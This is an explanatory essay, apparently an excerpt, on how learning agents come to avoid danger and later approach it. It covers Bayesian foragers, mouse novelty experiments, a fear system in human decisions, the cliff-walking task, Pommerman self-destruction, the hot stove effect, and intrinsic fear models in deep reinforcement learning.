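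The two rules are closely related. If the counts in the Beta distribution add up to N, the Bayesian update moves the estimate by 1/(N + 1) of the prediction error. Starting from Beta(1,4), the learning rate is therefore 1/6 on the first observation, 1/7 on the second and 1/8 on the third. The Bayesian forager learns less from each new observation because it has more earlier ones to weigh it against, while the error-driven forager's learning rate stays constant.

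This matters most when an attack comes late. Suppose both foragers see one after a hundred safe visits. The Bayesian's estimate rises from about 1% to 1.9%, and it keeps visiting. The error-driven forager's estimate jumps from almost zero to 10%, which is above the threshold, so it stays at home the next day. One more safe observation lowers the estimate to 9%, and it goes out again, so to an observer it would seem to have been frightened for a day.

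A constant learning rate gives recent events more weight, which can be useful. If predators come and go, a recent attack is more informative than a safe visit three months ago. A Bayesian forager that believed the hazard could change would also give recent events more weight. But the error-driven rule doesn't record how much evidence its estimate rests on, so it updates an estimate of 20% based on five observations in the same way as one based on fifty.

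### What information is worth

So far the forager has been able to learn about the site without visiting it. Suppose instead that it can't see the site from its refuge and learns only from its own visits. If it judges each visit only by that visit's payoff, it will never go, since the first visit is worth −1.2. But a visit also gives the forager information it can use on every later day.

A forager could visit the site every day until the predator catches it, then stay at home for good. Under the Beta(1,4) prior, the chance that the first k visits are all safe is 4/(4 + k), and the next visit is then worth 1 − 11/(5 + k) on average. The plan's expected total is the product of these two figures, summed over the days. Over ten days the plan loses about 2.5, over forty it comes out just ahead, and over a hundred it gains about 3. The early visits lose on average, but they help the forager find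 out whether the site is good, so the plan is worthwhile only if enough days remain to make up the loss.

Acting to gain information in this way is called exploration. Two foragers with the same prior and payoffs may therefore behave differently on the first day just because one has longer to live.

Information also becomes less useful as the forager learns. After a hundred safe visits, one more observation can't change what it does next, since even an attack would leave the estimate far below the threshold. An agent that explores well will therefore give up some reward for information early on and stop doing so later. If it explores an object that turns out to contain nothing useful, its interest will appear strong at first and then fade, even though its reward function hasn't changed.

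Designers often approximate the value of information with an exploration bonus, which is extra value that the agent adds to anything it knows little about. People seem to do something similar. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* (2008) reports that the model that best fitted participants' choices in a task with rewards gave new pictures higher starting values than familiar ones. A high starting estimate leads the learner to try new things, and disappointing results then lower the estimate. *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (2024) suggests a mechanism in which brief bursts of dopamine, a signalling chemical in the brain, help to represent how uncertain an estimate is.

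A new object may also be dangerous. An animal that meets one has to weigh what it might gain by looking closer against the chance of being hurt, and both estimates change as it looks.

### Twenty-six mice and a new object

In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) studied how mice handle this problem. They let each of 26 mice get used to an open arena for two days, then put an unfamiliar object in it and filmed the mouse over four more days. The object contained no food and never hurt the mice, and they were free to ignore it.

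Software tracked each mouse's nose and tail. In the first ten minutes with the object, every mouse approached with its nose towards the object and its tail behind it, a posture that makes retreat easy. After that, some mice began to expose their tails as they explored the object, which Akiti and colleagues treat as a sign of engagement, while others never did. These differences were stable, since the time a mouse spent near the object on the first day predicted the time it spent there on the second (r = 0.87). It didn't predict how much time the mouse had spent in that part of the arena before the object arrived.

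Nine other mice already knew the object but hadn't encountered it in this arena. They also kept their tails behind them at first, but they quickly switched to engaging with the object and spent more time near it than nine mice that had never seen it.

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, reanalysed the films of the 26 mice. They called approaches with the tail behind "cautious" and the others "confident", and sorted the mice into three groups. Twelve brave mice changed from cautious to confident approach and visited the object often, then less often. Five intermediate mice became confident and kept up their visits. Nine timid mice continued to approach only cautiously, usually less often than at the start.

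Someone who watched a brave mouse throughout the experiment might say it feared the object, then liked it, then grew bored with it. Shen and Dayan set out to produce this sequence, and the one seen in timid mice, from a single model of an agent that plans ahead while it learns.

### A model with danger, curiosity and risk aversion

The simulated mouse is either at the object or at a "nest", which stands for everywhere else. When it leaves the nest, it chooses a cautious or a confident approach and stays at the object for two, three or four time steps. It believes that a predator might detect it there and that, if detected, it would be more likely to die during a confident approach than a cautious one. It believes this even though neither the model nor the arena contains a predator.

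**The hazard prior.** The simulated mouse assumes that the hazard rises the longer it stays, because a predator has more time to notice it. Let θ₂, θ₃ and θ₄ be the extra chances of detection that come with the second, third and fourth steps. The probability of detection for a stay of three steps is then

h₃ = 1 − (1 − θ₂)(1 − θ₃)

and a stay of four steps adds a factor of (1 − θ₄). Each θ has its own Beta prior, and each step without detection adds 1 to its count of safe outcomes, exactly as in the forager's update.

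Experience with short visits therefore makes long ones look safer. Suppose θ₂ is 20% and θ₃ is 10%, so that a three-step stay has a hazard of 28%. If a series of two-step visits brings θ₂ down to 5%, the hazard of a three-step stay falls to 14.5%, although the mouse has never tried one. The mouse can thus progress from brief visits to longer ones.

Shen and Dayan fitted the model to each mouse separately. The fitted estimates for the second step were similar across groups, averaging 28% for timid mice and 22% for brave ones. The priors differed more in their estimates for longer stays, which were higher for timid mice, and in their width. Timid mice had narrow priors, like the forager's Beta(10,40), while brave mice had wide priors that a few safe visits could change a great deal. After ten visits, the estimated hazard was close to zero for one brave mouse but had hardly changed for one timid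 mouse.

**The exploration pool.** A full calculation of what the mouse might learn about the object's benefits would have been very demanding, so Shen and Dayan used an exploration bonus that drains and refills. The pool starts at a level G₀. Each step at the object pays out a fraction w of whatever is left, and the pool also regains a fixed amount f per step, up to its original level:

G ← min{(1 − w)G + f, G₀}

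The fraction is larger for confident approaches, since a mouse that isn't watching for predators can examine the object more closely. With a pool of 10 and a fraction of 0.11, for example, the first confident step is worth 1.1. After ten such steps without refilling, the pool has fallen to about 3.1 and the next step is worth 0.34. The simulated mouse then waits at the nest until the pool has recovered enough to justify the danger. Refilling represents forgetting, or a belief that the object may have changed.

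Shen and Dayan use the bonus pool as a stand-in for uncertainty about whether the object has any benefits. In the full calculation, the rewards would stay fixed and only the mouse's beliefs about them would change. In the model's equations, the simulated mouse collects the bonus as a reward, so its reward function, and therefore its goal, can seem to change over time.

The third component is an aversion to risk. The simulated mouse maximises the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all outcomes, a measure that economists call conditional value at risk. The fraction of outcomes included in this average is written here as q, because Shen and Dayan's symbol, α, could be confused with the learning rate. When q is 1, the mouse averages over all outcomes, and when q is 0.25, it considers only the worst quarter.

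Suppose the forager estimates the hazard of a visit at 5%. The average over all outcomes is 0.45, so it should go. The worst half of outcomes contains all the captures but only some of the meals, and its average is (−10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.45)/0.5 = −0.1, so a forager that considers only that half stays at home. In general, if the forager considers only the worst fraction q of outcomes and the hazard p is smaller than q, the visit is worth 1 − 11p/q. Considering only the worst outcomes therefore has the same effect as dividing the hazard by q. Shen and Dayan apply the measure afresh at every step of the mouse's plan, which is more complicated but also gives extra weight to detection and death.

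Together these parts reproduce the main patterns. All the simulated mice begin cautiously, because the possible danger outweighs the possible reward. For a brave mouse, the estimated hazard falls faster than the pool drains, so longer and more confident visits soon become worthwhile. These visits drain the pool faster, and once it is low the mouse comes less often. For a timid mouse, the pool runs low while the estimated hazard is still high. It retreats to the nest and returns for a short, cautious look whenever the pool has refilled. Intermediate mice keep coming because their pool is large or refills quickly.

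In the model, a timid mouse stays timid largely because its visits are too few and too short for it to learn that the object is harmless. Shen and Dayan predict that even the most timid mice would eventually become confident, since every visit lowers the estimated hazard a little, but the experiment was too short to test this.

### Pessimism or risk aversion

Shen and Dayan could not tell from the mice's behaviour whether a timid mouse has a pessimistic prior or a strong aversion to risk. Among the model settings that fitted a given mouse well, a more optimistic prior could offset greater risk aversion, and vice versa.

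A forager that estimates the hazard at 20% and averages over all outcomes values a visit at −1.2. A forager that estimates the hazard at 5% but considers only the worst quarter of outcomes arrives at the same value, because the hazard makes up 20% of that quarter (0.05/0.25). If the true hazard is 5%, only the first forager is mistaken about the world. The second evaluates outcomes differently, which is closer to having a different goal.

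Priors alone could fit all 26 mice about as well as the complete model, but differences in risk aversion alone, with the same prior for every mouse, could not. Some mice, for example, moved up from two-step visits to three-step ones but never to four, and the model can match them only if they expect the fourth step to be especially dangerous. A general dislike of bad outcomes doesn't produce such a specific limit. These results somewhat favour priors, though Shen and Dayan mention both without showing them, and the priors have six adjustable numbers per mouse while risk aversion has one.

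A longer experiment with a different object might better distinguish a pessimistic prior from risk aversion. Evidence eventually overwhelms a prior, but risk aversion remains after learning is complete, as Shen and Dayan point out. Suppose a site has a true hazard of 7%. A forager that averages over all outcomes and can watch the site for long enough will end up visiting it, however pessimistic it was at first. A forager that considers only the worst half of outcomes will never visit, because it treats the hazard as 0.07/0.5, or 14%, which is well above the threshold of 1/11. A harmless object is about the least informative choice, because the estimated hazard falls towards zero and both kinds of forager eventually approach.

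Shen and Dayan also fitted the model to the nine mice that already knew the object, and classed eight as brave and one as intermediate. Compared with the brave mice for which the object was new, these mice had lower and more certain estimates of the hazard and a smaller exploration pool, as expected of animals that had already examined the object. But they were also less risk-averse in the fit. If risk aversion is a lasting trait, meeting an object beforehand shouldn't change it. It's more likely that the fit attributed some of the prior's effect to risk aversion, but the data can't settle this either.

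Shen and Dayan fitted the model's nine adjustable numbers for each mouse to only four or five summary figures, such as the time of the switch to confident approach and the average length of a visit. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that mice compute anything like this. The misfits are more informative. Simulated visits can only get longer, while a few real mice made shorter visits towards the end. Simulated visits can become rarer but not more frequent, and the model fits poorly when a mouse jumps straight from short visits to long ones. It also treats the rest of the arena as a safe nest, although the mice spent much less time in the centre of the arena once the object was there.

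### Growing fear or fading interest

Akiti and colleagues have a rival account of the same mice, in which the mouse learns to predict the threat at each point on the way to the object, without planning or representing a predator. It learns by temporal-difference learning, a version of the error-driven rule in which the prediction for each moment moves towards the prediction for the next. Expectations therefore spread backwards from the object to the approach.

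The threat prediction for a new object starts above zero, before anything has happened. Akiti and colleagues call this a "shaping bonus", a first guess that guides behaviour until experience corrects it. They propose that it depends on how striking the object is to the mouse's senses, and that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, carries it. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017), Menegas, Babayan and colleagues had found that dopamine there responds strongly to new cues and that the response later declines, depending on what the cue predicts. In another part of the striatum, dopamine didn't respond to new cues until the mice had experienced them with a reward.

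In a simplified version with two points, the threat prediction starts at 1 at the object and 0 just before it, and the learning rate is 0.1. On each contact, the prediction just before the object moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction at the object, and the prediction at the object falls by a tenth because nothing bad happens. The prediction just before the object rises to 0.10 after one contact, 0.18 after two and 0.33 after five. It peaks at 0.39 after nine or ten contacts and then declines towards zero. A mouse that turns back when this prediction exceeds 0.3 will therefore approach the object a few times and then start to avoid it. If the prediction at the object starts at 0.5 instead of 1, the peak is only 0.19, so the same mouse goes on to engage with the object.

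Akiti and colleagues also had the simulated mouse track how uncertain its prediction is, which accounts for its cautious posture at the start. A mouse with a low initial prediction is cautious only until it becomes more certain, while one with a high initial prediction becomes avoidant and so misses the experience that would have corrected it.

The two accounts differ on what happens inside a timid mouse as it withdraws. Akiti and colleagues propose that its fear grows over the first few visits. Shen and Dayan propose that its estimate of the danger falls from the start, but its interest in the object falls faster. Because the retreat looks the same in both cases, a researcher could try to distinguish them by measuring how much food it takes to draw a timid mouse to the object at the beginning and after it has withdrawn. Each test should use different mice so that learning from the first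 doesn't affect the second. Mice tested after withdrawing should need more food if fear has grown, and less if the estimated danger has fallen.

Evidence from the brain supports Akiti and colleagues' account more strongly than behaviour alone could. They recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 15 mice, and those with stronger responses to the object spent less time near it and took longer to expose their tails. In another experiment, they destroyed the dopamine cells that supply this region in 17 mice and compared them with 17 controls. The mice without these cells still kept their tails behind them at first, but later engaged with the object more than the controls did. The result shows that the region restrains engagement, though Shen and Dayan can fit it into their account by supposing that this dopamine sets the hazard prior or the assumed harm of an attack.

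Akiti and colleagues found that a different model, in which dopamine predicts how striking the object is and too much of it causes avoidance, could also produce the variety of behaviour. *Novelty Influences Dopamine Responses to Conditioned and Unconditioned Aversive Stimuli* (2025) cautions more generally that many models of dopamine as a prediction error can't explain behaviour that novelty controls. A starting prediction of the kind Akiti and colleagues propose is one way to fill that gap. Shen and Dayan's model explains why timid mice keep coming back for an occasional look, which the rival model doesn't address.

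### A separate system for fear

Both models of the mice use a single running judgement of whether an approach is worthwhile. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2024) propose that people have two systems. One learns the overall value of each action, with rewards and punishments added together. The other, their Pavlovian fear system, learns only about punishment and pushes the person to withdraw from whatever predicts it. The proposal addresses their "safety-efficiency dilemma", in which an agent has to try things to learn quickly but may suffer serious harm in doing so. In the forager's calculation, later meals can always make up for an early capture, which isn't true for an animal that can die.

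In the model, a weight w between 0 and 1 sets the influence of fear. The tendency to approach is (1 − w) times the learned value of approaching. The tendency to withdraw is (1 − w) times the learned value of withdrawing, plus w times the expected punishment. Both systems learn by the error-driven rule.

This can also move the forager from avoidance to approach. Suppose it has correctly learned that the hazard is 5%, so that a visit is worth 0.45, staying at home is worth 0, and the expected punishment is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If w is 0.6, the tendency to visit is 0.18 and the tendency to stay away is 0.30. If w falls to 0.3, they become 0.315 and 0.15. The forager now favours the visit because fear has less influence on its choice, although its estimate of the danger and its payoffs are unchanged.

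Mahajan and colleagues suggest that this weight should depend on uncertainty. In their flexible version, w follows a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, so fear influences the agent strongly while outcomes are surprising and less once they become predictable. They first tested this in simulations where an agent crosses a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. Among agents with a fixed weight, 0.5 gave the least pain but slowed learning, and the agent at 0.9 did badly on both because it lost track of the goal. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the one at 0.5 and reached the goal in fewer steps. But Mahajan and colleagues tuned the flexible rule separately for each grid, and they claim only that some setting of it eases the trade-off between safety and speed.

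They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. On each of 240 trials a jellyfish appeared in one of four colours, and the participant either touched it or drew back. Some trials ended in a painful electric shock. For one colour, touching the jellyfish prevented the shock 80% of the time, and for another, drawing back did. During the first half of the experiment, the other two colours carried a 50% chance of a shock whatever the participant did. In the second half, participants could control these shocks too, by touching the jellyfish for one colour and drawing back for the other.

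Participants received 89 shocks on average. They would have received about 120 by guessing and could have expected 66 by making the right choice on every trial, so they had learned a good deal. Mahajan and colleagues compared four models of their choices, and the one with a flexible fear weight fitted best, whether or not reaction times were included. The fitted weight declined over the experiment, as the proposal predicts.

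The direct tests gave weaker support. If fear pushes people to withdraw, they should draw back too often when touching is correct, and do so less as outcomes become more predictable. Neither effect was statistically significant, in choices or in reaction times, although the overall bias in choices came close (p = 0.0504). Mahajan and colleagues attribute this to their measures, which can't distinguish fearful withdrawals from random ones. Participants touched the jellyfish more often than they drew back, and adding a constant preference for touching improved the models' fit more than the flexible weight did.

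The design also has the same weakness as the forager and the timer. Uncertainty always fell from the first half to the second, so a fear weight that declined on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the participant experienced, could look much like one that depends on experience. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include colours whose outcomes become less certain. The fear weight should rise again for those colours only if it depends on experience.

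They don't claim that a separate fear system is necessary; a single system that weights punishments more heavily might behave similarly. They do distinguish their model from conditional value at risk, in which an agent attends only to the worst outcomes. In their view, such an agent chooses correctly for the wrong objective, while a fear system biases choices away from those that would best serve the right objective. On this reading, staying at home serves a risk-averse forager's goal but interferes with a fearful forager's.

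## When early avoidance fades and when it persists

So far, the food site has been equally dangerous for every forager. But danger often also depends on the agent's skill, as a steep path is more dangerous for a novice than for a guide. An agent may therefore avoid something while unskilled and approach it after improving, and its estimate of the danger may be right both times. However, skill usually comes from practice, and an agent that stays away gets no practice and often no new information, so some early avoidance never ends.

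### Walking along a cliff

In a standard textbook task, an agent crosses a grid four squares high and twelve wide, from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, but stepping onto a cliff square earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps. A detour along the top row takes 17.

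While it learns, the agent explores by picking one of its four moves at random on a fraction ε of its steps. On all other steps it takes the move it currently rates highest. With ε at 10%, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. Over ten squares, the chance of a fall is about 22%, so the edge route loses more than 20 points to falls on average and saves only four steps.

Whether the agent takes this into account depends on its learning rule. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, store a value for each move in each square. After every step, they adjust the value of the last move towards the reward plus the value of the next move. Q-learning uses the value of the best move available next, while SARSA uses the value of the move the agent actually makes, even if it is random.

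Suppose the best move from an edge square is worth −10 and stepping off the cliff is worth −110. When a Q-learning agent reaches that square, it always adjusts its estimate of the move that brought it there towards −1 − 10 = −11. A SARSA agent instead adjusts towards −111 on the 2.5% of occasions when its next move takes it over the edge, which lowers the average target by 2.5 points.

These deductions accumulate along the edge, so SARSA learns the longer route through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning learns the edge route, which would be best without the random moves. Its values are calculated as if the agent never moved at random, so it keeps falling off during training and receives less reward than SARSA.

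If the designer then gradually lowers ε to zero, SARSA moves to the edge too. For small ε, the expected penalty from falling is about 10 × (ε/4) × 100, or 250ε, which is less than the penalty for the four extra steps once ε is below 1.6%. An observer would see the agent keep well away from the cliff at first and later walk right beside it. The penalty for a fall is 100 throughout, though the agent might seem to mind falling less than it used to. Its early caution was justified, unlike that of the cautious forager at a safe site, because the edge was dangerous while the agent made a random move on one step in ten.

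This change isn't guaranteed. SARSA has to keep trying the edge to learn that it has become safer. If the designer removes the random moves too quickly, the agent will stay on the top row and keep the values for the edge that it learned when it was still slipping.

### Bombs that kill beginners

The designer removes the slips in cliff walking, but in many tasks an agent has to get rid of its mistakes through practice, which is difficult when practice is deadly. Pommerman, a research version of the 1983 console game Bomberman, is a clear example. *Pommerman* (2018), by Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, introduced the game. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, boxed in by wooden walls. They can clear the walls and eliminate opponents only with bombs. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it and kills anyone within reach, including the agent that placed it.

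Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how likely a beginner that moves at random after placing a bomb is to kill itself, by counting the sequences of moves that end within reach of the flames. The beginner has nine moves before the explosion and five options for each (four directions, or staying put), which makes 5⁹, or nearly two million, possible sequences. On a typical starting board, the four agents' chances of killing themselves were 38%, 38%, 39% and 46%. On the best possible board, which is empty with the agent in the centre, the chance was 16%. In the worst case they describe, a long corridor, only one sequence is safe.

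An agent may well need eight bombs to clear a path to its opponents. If each bomb it places has a 40% chance of killing it, its chance of killing itself along the way is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%. Even at 16% per bomb, it would be about 75%.

A simplified calculation shows why a beginner is right to avoid bombs. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose also that an agent that never places a bomb always draws, while one that places eight bombs wins if it survives them all and loses otherwise. If each bomb has a probability x of killing the agent, bombing is worthwhile only when (1 − x)⁸ is above one half, so x must be below about 8.3%. A beginner with a 40% risk per bomb would average −0.97 per game. Halving the risk to 20% would raise the average only to −0.66, while an expert with a 1% risk would average +0.85. The beginner therefore does best by not placing bombs, but then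 it never gets the practice it needs to become an expert.

Resnick and colleagues warn that agents can get stuck at this point, avoiding blowing themselves up by never using a bomb. Opponents often blow themselves up, which can make this worse because an agent that has done nothing then receives the reward for winning. Such an agent would look peaceful to an observer, but its reward function still favours eliminating the others.

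Gao and colleagues removed most of the danger by adding a module that, before each move, rules out any option that would leave the agent unable to escape the bombs in time. The agent learns by trial and error among the remaining moves. The researchers tested the module with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, against opponents that never move. The agent learned to win with the module, but without it, its success rate was still zero after five days of training and some 400,000 games.

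The agents trained with the module had played only against motionless opponents, but they also did well against SimpleAgent, the game's standard hand-written player. In three sets of 100 four-way games against three copies of SimpleAgent, they won 43, 40 and 42 games. A player as strong as SimpleAgent would win about 25 per set. They won about 70% of team games.

Results like these may be due in large part to the module. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019), in *Skynet*, describe an agent that used a similar filter and came second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition. *The Deep Agents*, an undated project page by a team that trained its own Pommerman players, reports that Skynet came fifth overall and that an agent choosing at random among the moves the filter allowed came seventh. The page is a weak source, but if it is right, Skynet's learning added little to what the filter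 achieved alone.

The same team trained a filtered agent for about 320,000 games, but it never learned to bomb through walls to reach an opponent. Removing the danger lets an agent practise, but the agent must also come across a reward often enough to learn which behaviour earns it.

A more recent system addresses that problem through the rewards. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, start with motionless opponents, then use opponents that move, and finally ones that also place bombs. They give the agent a mixture of two rewards, one for exploring the board and one for the result of the game. The weight on exploration is

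1 − tanh(1.2x)

where x is the average number of enemies who die per game, and tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. When no enemies die, exploration has all the weight, so the agent can blow itself up without a penalty. With one death per game the weight falls to about 0.17, and with two to about 0.02. The agent took about 5 million steps to reach a 55% win rate against motionless opponents.

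When the opponents began to move, the agent's results worsened, the weight on exploration rose again, and the agent started experimenting again. An agent whose exploration reward declined on a fixed schedule got stuck at this stage, though Huynh and colleagues note that a better schedule might have helped. After further training against copies of itself, their agent beat Skynet in 96% of games. It still lost most games to programs that search ahead through possible moves, winning 30% against one and less than 10% against several others.

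In this system the reward function does change during training. The agent began by blowing things up as an end in itself and later played to win, and an observer who concluded from this that its rewards had changed would be right.

### The hot stove effect

Avoidance can also persist when an agent has the skill it needs but has been unlucky. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. An agent keeps choosing an option it overestimates and so finds out that it was wrong, but it stops choosing an option it underestimates, so it never discovers that mistake.

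Suppose a risky option pays +2 or −1 with equal chance, for an average of 0.5, and a safe option always pays 0. A learner starts with the risky option and switches to the safe one for good if its average payoff so far falls below 0.

Let r be the probability that this ever happens. The average is negative exactly when the total is negative, so we need to follow only the total, which starts at 0. With probability ½ the first payoff is −1 and the learner quits at once. Otherwise the total is 2, and it has to fall by 3 before the learner quits. Since losses come one unit at a time, the total has to fall by one unit three separate times, and each of these falls has the same probability r as the original one. Therefore

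r = ½ + ½r³

The solutions to this equation are 1, (√5 − 1)/2 (about 0.618) and a negative number. The answer is 0.618 rather than 1 because the option yields a gain on average, which lets some learners' totals rise without ever falling below zero. About 62% of learners therefore abandon the better option permanently.

Most learners who give up the option do so early. Half of all learners quit after a single try, and another 6% after four. Of those still choosing the option after 13 tries, only about 3.5% ever give it up. Those who stay eventually learn that the option is worth about 0.5, while those who quit are left with a negative estimate. The average final estimate across all learners is about −0.33.

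Optimistic errors don't last in the same way. If the risky option paid −2 or +1 instead, a learner might begin with a lucky run, but it would keep choosing the option until its losses outweighed its early gains. Every learner would eventually make the right choice and quit.

Other rules for giving up have similar effects. *Performance Dynamics and Termination Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes someone who tries a new route to work and gives up once they have had at least as many bad days as good ones. If the route is good on 60% of days, the same kind of calculation gives an 80% chance that they eventually give up.

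The forager faces this problem if it can't see the food site from its refuge. Suppose it starts with a Beta(1,14) prior. It then estimates the hazard at 1/15, or 6.7%, and begins to visit. After one capture in n visits, its estimate is 2/(15 + n), which is below the threshold of 1/11 only if n is at least 8. A forager that judges each visit on its own will therefore stay home for good if the predator catches it on any of its first seven visits. If the true hazard is 5%, this happens to 30% of foragers, even though the site is worth visiting. A forager that could watch others at the site would keep learning after its capture and would probably go back.

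Someone who watched the learners choose between the two payoffs might conclude that most of them disliked risk. None of them would abandon an option that always paid 0.5, even though it would be worth the same on average as the risky one. Denrell and March argue that people and organisations can appear averse to risk, or unwilling to change, because of how they learn from experience rather than what they want. Denrell and March find the same bias against new options, which also take several tries before their value is clear.

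### Partial avoidance and Bayesian learners

The bias can appear even when an agent doesn't give up an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an animal that prefers one kind of plant but still comes across another while it forages. The animal learns about both, but more slowly about the one it likes less.

In his main illustration, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The learner then averages all its samples. Across learners, the mean of these averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative, although the true value is 0.

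This happens because later samples dilute a good start more than a bad one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more samples with an expected value of 0 bring the expected average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, one more sample brings it up only to −2/3. Denrell proves that the same bias arises for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression always leads to more samples. It also arises if the learner gives more weight to recent payoffs. The bias fades with experience because the learner never stops sampling altogether. The learners who drop an option for good never correct their estimates.

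Bayesian learners take sample size into account, and Denrell shows that their beliefs are unbiased on average. If the true values of the options are spread evenly around 0, the learners' beliefs also average 0. But in his simulations, with the same rule of ten more samples or one, 53.4% of learners ended up with a negative belief, and 57.7% did when the payoffs were noisier. The learners with negative beliefs have seen less evidence, so they hold milder beliefs, which are balanced out by a smaller number of strongly positive ones.

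Denrell proves that most learners' beliefs about the value of their option fall below the average value of all the options. He describes this as most learners underestimating their option, but a belief can be below that average without being below the option's true value. The result matters to an observer because more than half of a population of perfectly rational learners can think poorly of what they have tried when only half of the options are below average.

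Evidence from people is mixed. Denrell cites experiments that support the effect and studies that use it to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. Someone who distrusts strangers and avoids them doesn't find out that some are honest.

On the other hand, Biele, Erev and Ert (2009), in *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, found that the typical participant in their two experiments did not learn to avoid risk. Participants chose repeatedly between options whose payoffs changed over time. They were most likely to take a risk after a risky choice that won, less likely after a risky choice that lost, and least likely after a safe choice.

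Biele and colleagues explain these choices with a model in which people rely on a few past experiences from similar situations. The hot stove effect requires that a bad average keeps the learner away, but a person who relies on a few memories, or who expects conditions to change, has less reason to treat a loss as final. The result counts against assuming that people generally learn to avoid risk in this way, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic of the effect.

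### Remedies and their costs

A designer can counter the hot stove effect by making the learner start out optimistic. If the learner with the +2 or −1 option behaves as if it had already received two payoffs of +2, its total starts at 4 and has to fall by 5 before it quits. This reduces the share of learners that abandon the better option from 62% to about 9% (0.618⁵).

The same optimism makes the learner slower to give up a bad option. If the payoffs are −2 or +1, an ordinary learner loses 1 or 2 points before it quits, while an optimistic one loses 5 or 6. Denrell and March make the general point that learning more slowly, or remembering less reliably, protects good options from early rejection but also makes the learner persist with bad ones.

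The optimism created by high starting values is also temporary. Once experience has replaced those values, nothing prompts the agent to retry an abandoned option, even if the option has since improved.

Another remedy is to make the learner try the +2 or −1 option ten times before judging it, which lowers the chance that it ever quits to about 24%. With the bad option, the learner loses 5 to 6 points on average, about as much as with the optimistic start, but forced sampling protects the good option less well. An optimistic learner can still quit early after a run of bad results, while a forced learner must finish all ten tries and may then judge a good option on unlucky results.

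A designer can also spread the forced tries over the agent's whole life by having it occasionally choose at random, as the cliff walker does. In a standard textbook test with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten options, a learner that always chose the option with the best record found the best option in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first tries of the best option were disappointing and it never went back. A learner that chose at random 10% of the time usually found the best option, but its continued random choices meant it could never choose that option more than 91% of the time.

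Random choices ignore past results, so some algorithms instead use an exploration bonus that grows slowly while an option goes untried. The agent eventually tries every option again, but it takes longer to return to those with poor records.

These remedies suit agents that can recover from an occasional bad outcome, but a single forced try may kill an animal. The random moves that correct the hot stove effect also send the cliff walker over the edge and kill the beginner in Pommerman.

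When mistakes are deadly, safe practice is the better remedy. A designer can filter out fatal moves, begin with harmless opponents, or waive the penalty for dying. In their account of Skynet, Gao and colleagues suggest that a designer could remove the filter once the agent has acquired some basic skills. Removing it needs care, because an agent that has always had the filter has never seen what happens after a fatal move. Its estimates for those moves are therefore not based on experience, and it may still have to learn about them by dying.

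### Forgetting a danger

An agent can forget what it learned from real accidents. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They study deep Q-networks, which replace Q-learning's table of values with a neural network.

When an agent stores its values in a table, updating the value for one situation leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, the same connections contribute to the values of many situations, so training on one situation can alter the values of others. The network's values stay accurate only for situations that continue to appear in its training data.

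Such an agent trains on samples of its stored experiences, and the store typically holds only recent ones. At first the agent has many accidents and learns to avoid them. The store then fills with safe experiences, and the old accidents drop out. If the network's values for dangerous situations then drift upwards, nothing corrects them, and eventually the agent returns to those situations and has another accident. A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because its size makes no difference once the store contains no examples of it.

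Keeping every experience helps only for a while. If an agent has 100 accidents in its first 10,000 steps and none afterwards, accidents fall from 1% of its experience to 0.001% after 10 million steps, so the network will hardly ever train on them.

Avoidance cuts off new evidence here, as it does in the hot stove effect, but the avoidance can fade instead of persisting. A learner that stores its estimate as a number keeps that estimate while it stays away, even if it is wrong, whereas a network's estimate may change during that time even if it was right. An observer who saw the network-based agent return to the danger might think that it no longer minded the accidents, although the penalty in its reward function has not changed.

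Lipton and colleagues add a second network, which they call a fear model. Whenever the agent has an accident, it saves the last few situations that led up to it in a separate store and never discards them. It saves situations from further back as safe examples. The fear model trains on equal numbers of both and learns to predict the probability F that an accident will follow within a set number of steps. When the main network learns the value of a move, it adjusts towards

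reward + value of the best next move − λF

where the number λ sets the strength of the fear and F applies to the situation that the move leads to. (The value of the next move may also carry a discount.) If λ is 2 and the fear model puts the chance of an accident at 90%, the move looks 1.8 points worse. The arrangement resembles the separate fear system that Mahajan and colleagues propose for people, except that the weight on fear rises to a fixed level and stays there, instead of falling as outcomes become predictable.

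In two simple test problems, ordinary deep Q-networks kept returning to disaster for as long as they went on learning, while agents with the fear model learned to avoid it indefinitely. Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on Atari video games, counting each lost life as an accident. The fear model raised the agent's score in Seaquest, raised the score and reduced the number of lives lost in Asteroids, and produced the greatest improvement in Freeway. They found that the model has to detect danger early enough, because an accident may already be unavoidable one or two steps before it happens.

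Research on artificial fear has continued. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) draws on reinforcement learning and on studies of human phobias and of how learned fears fade.

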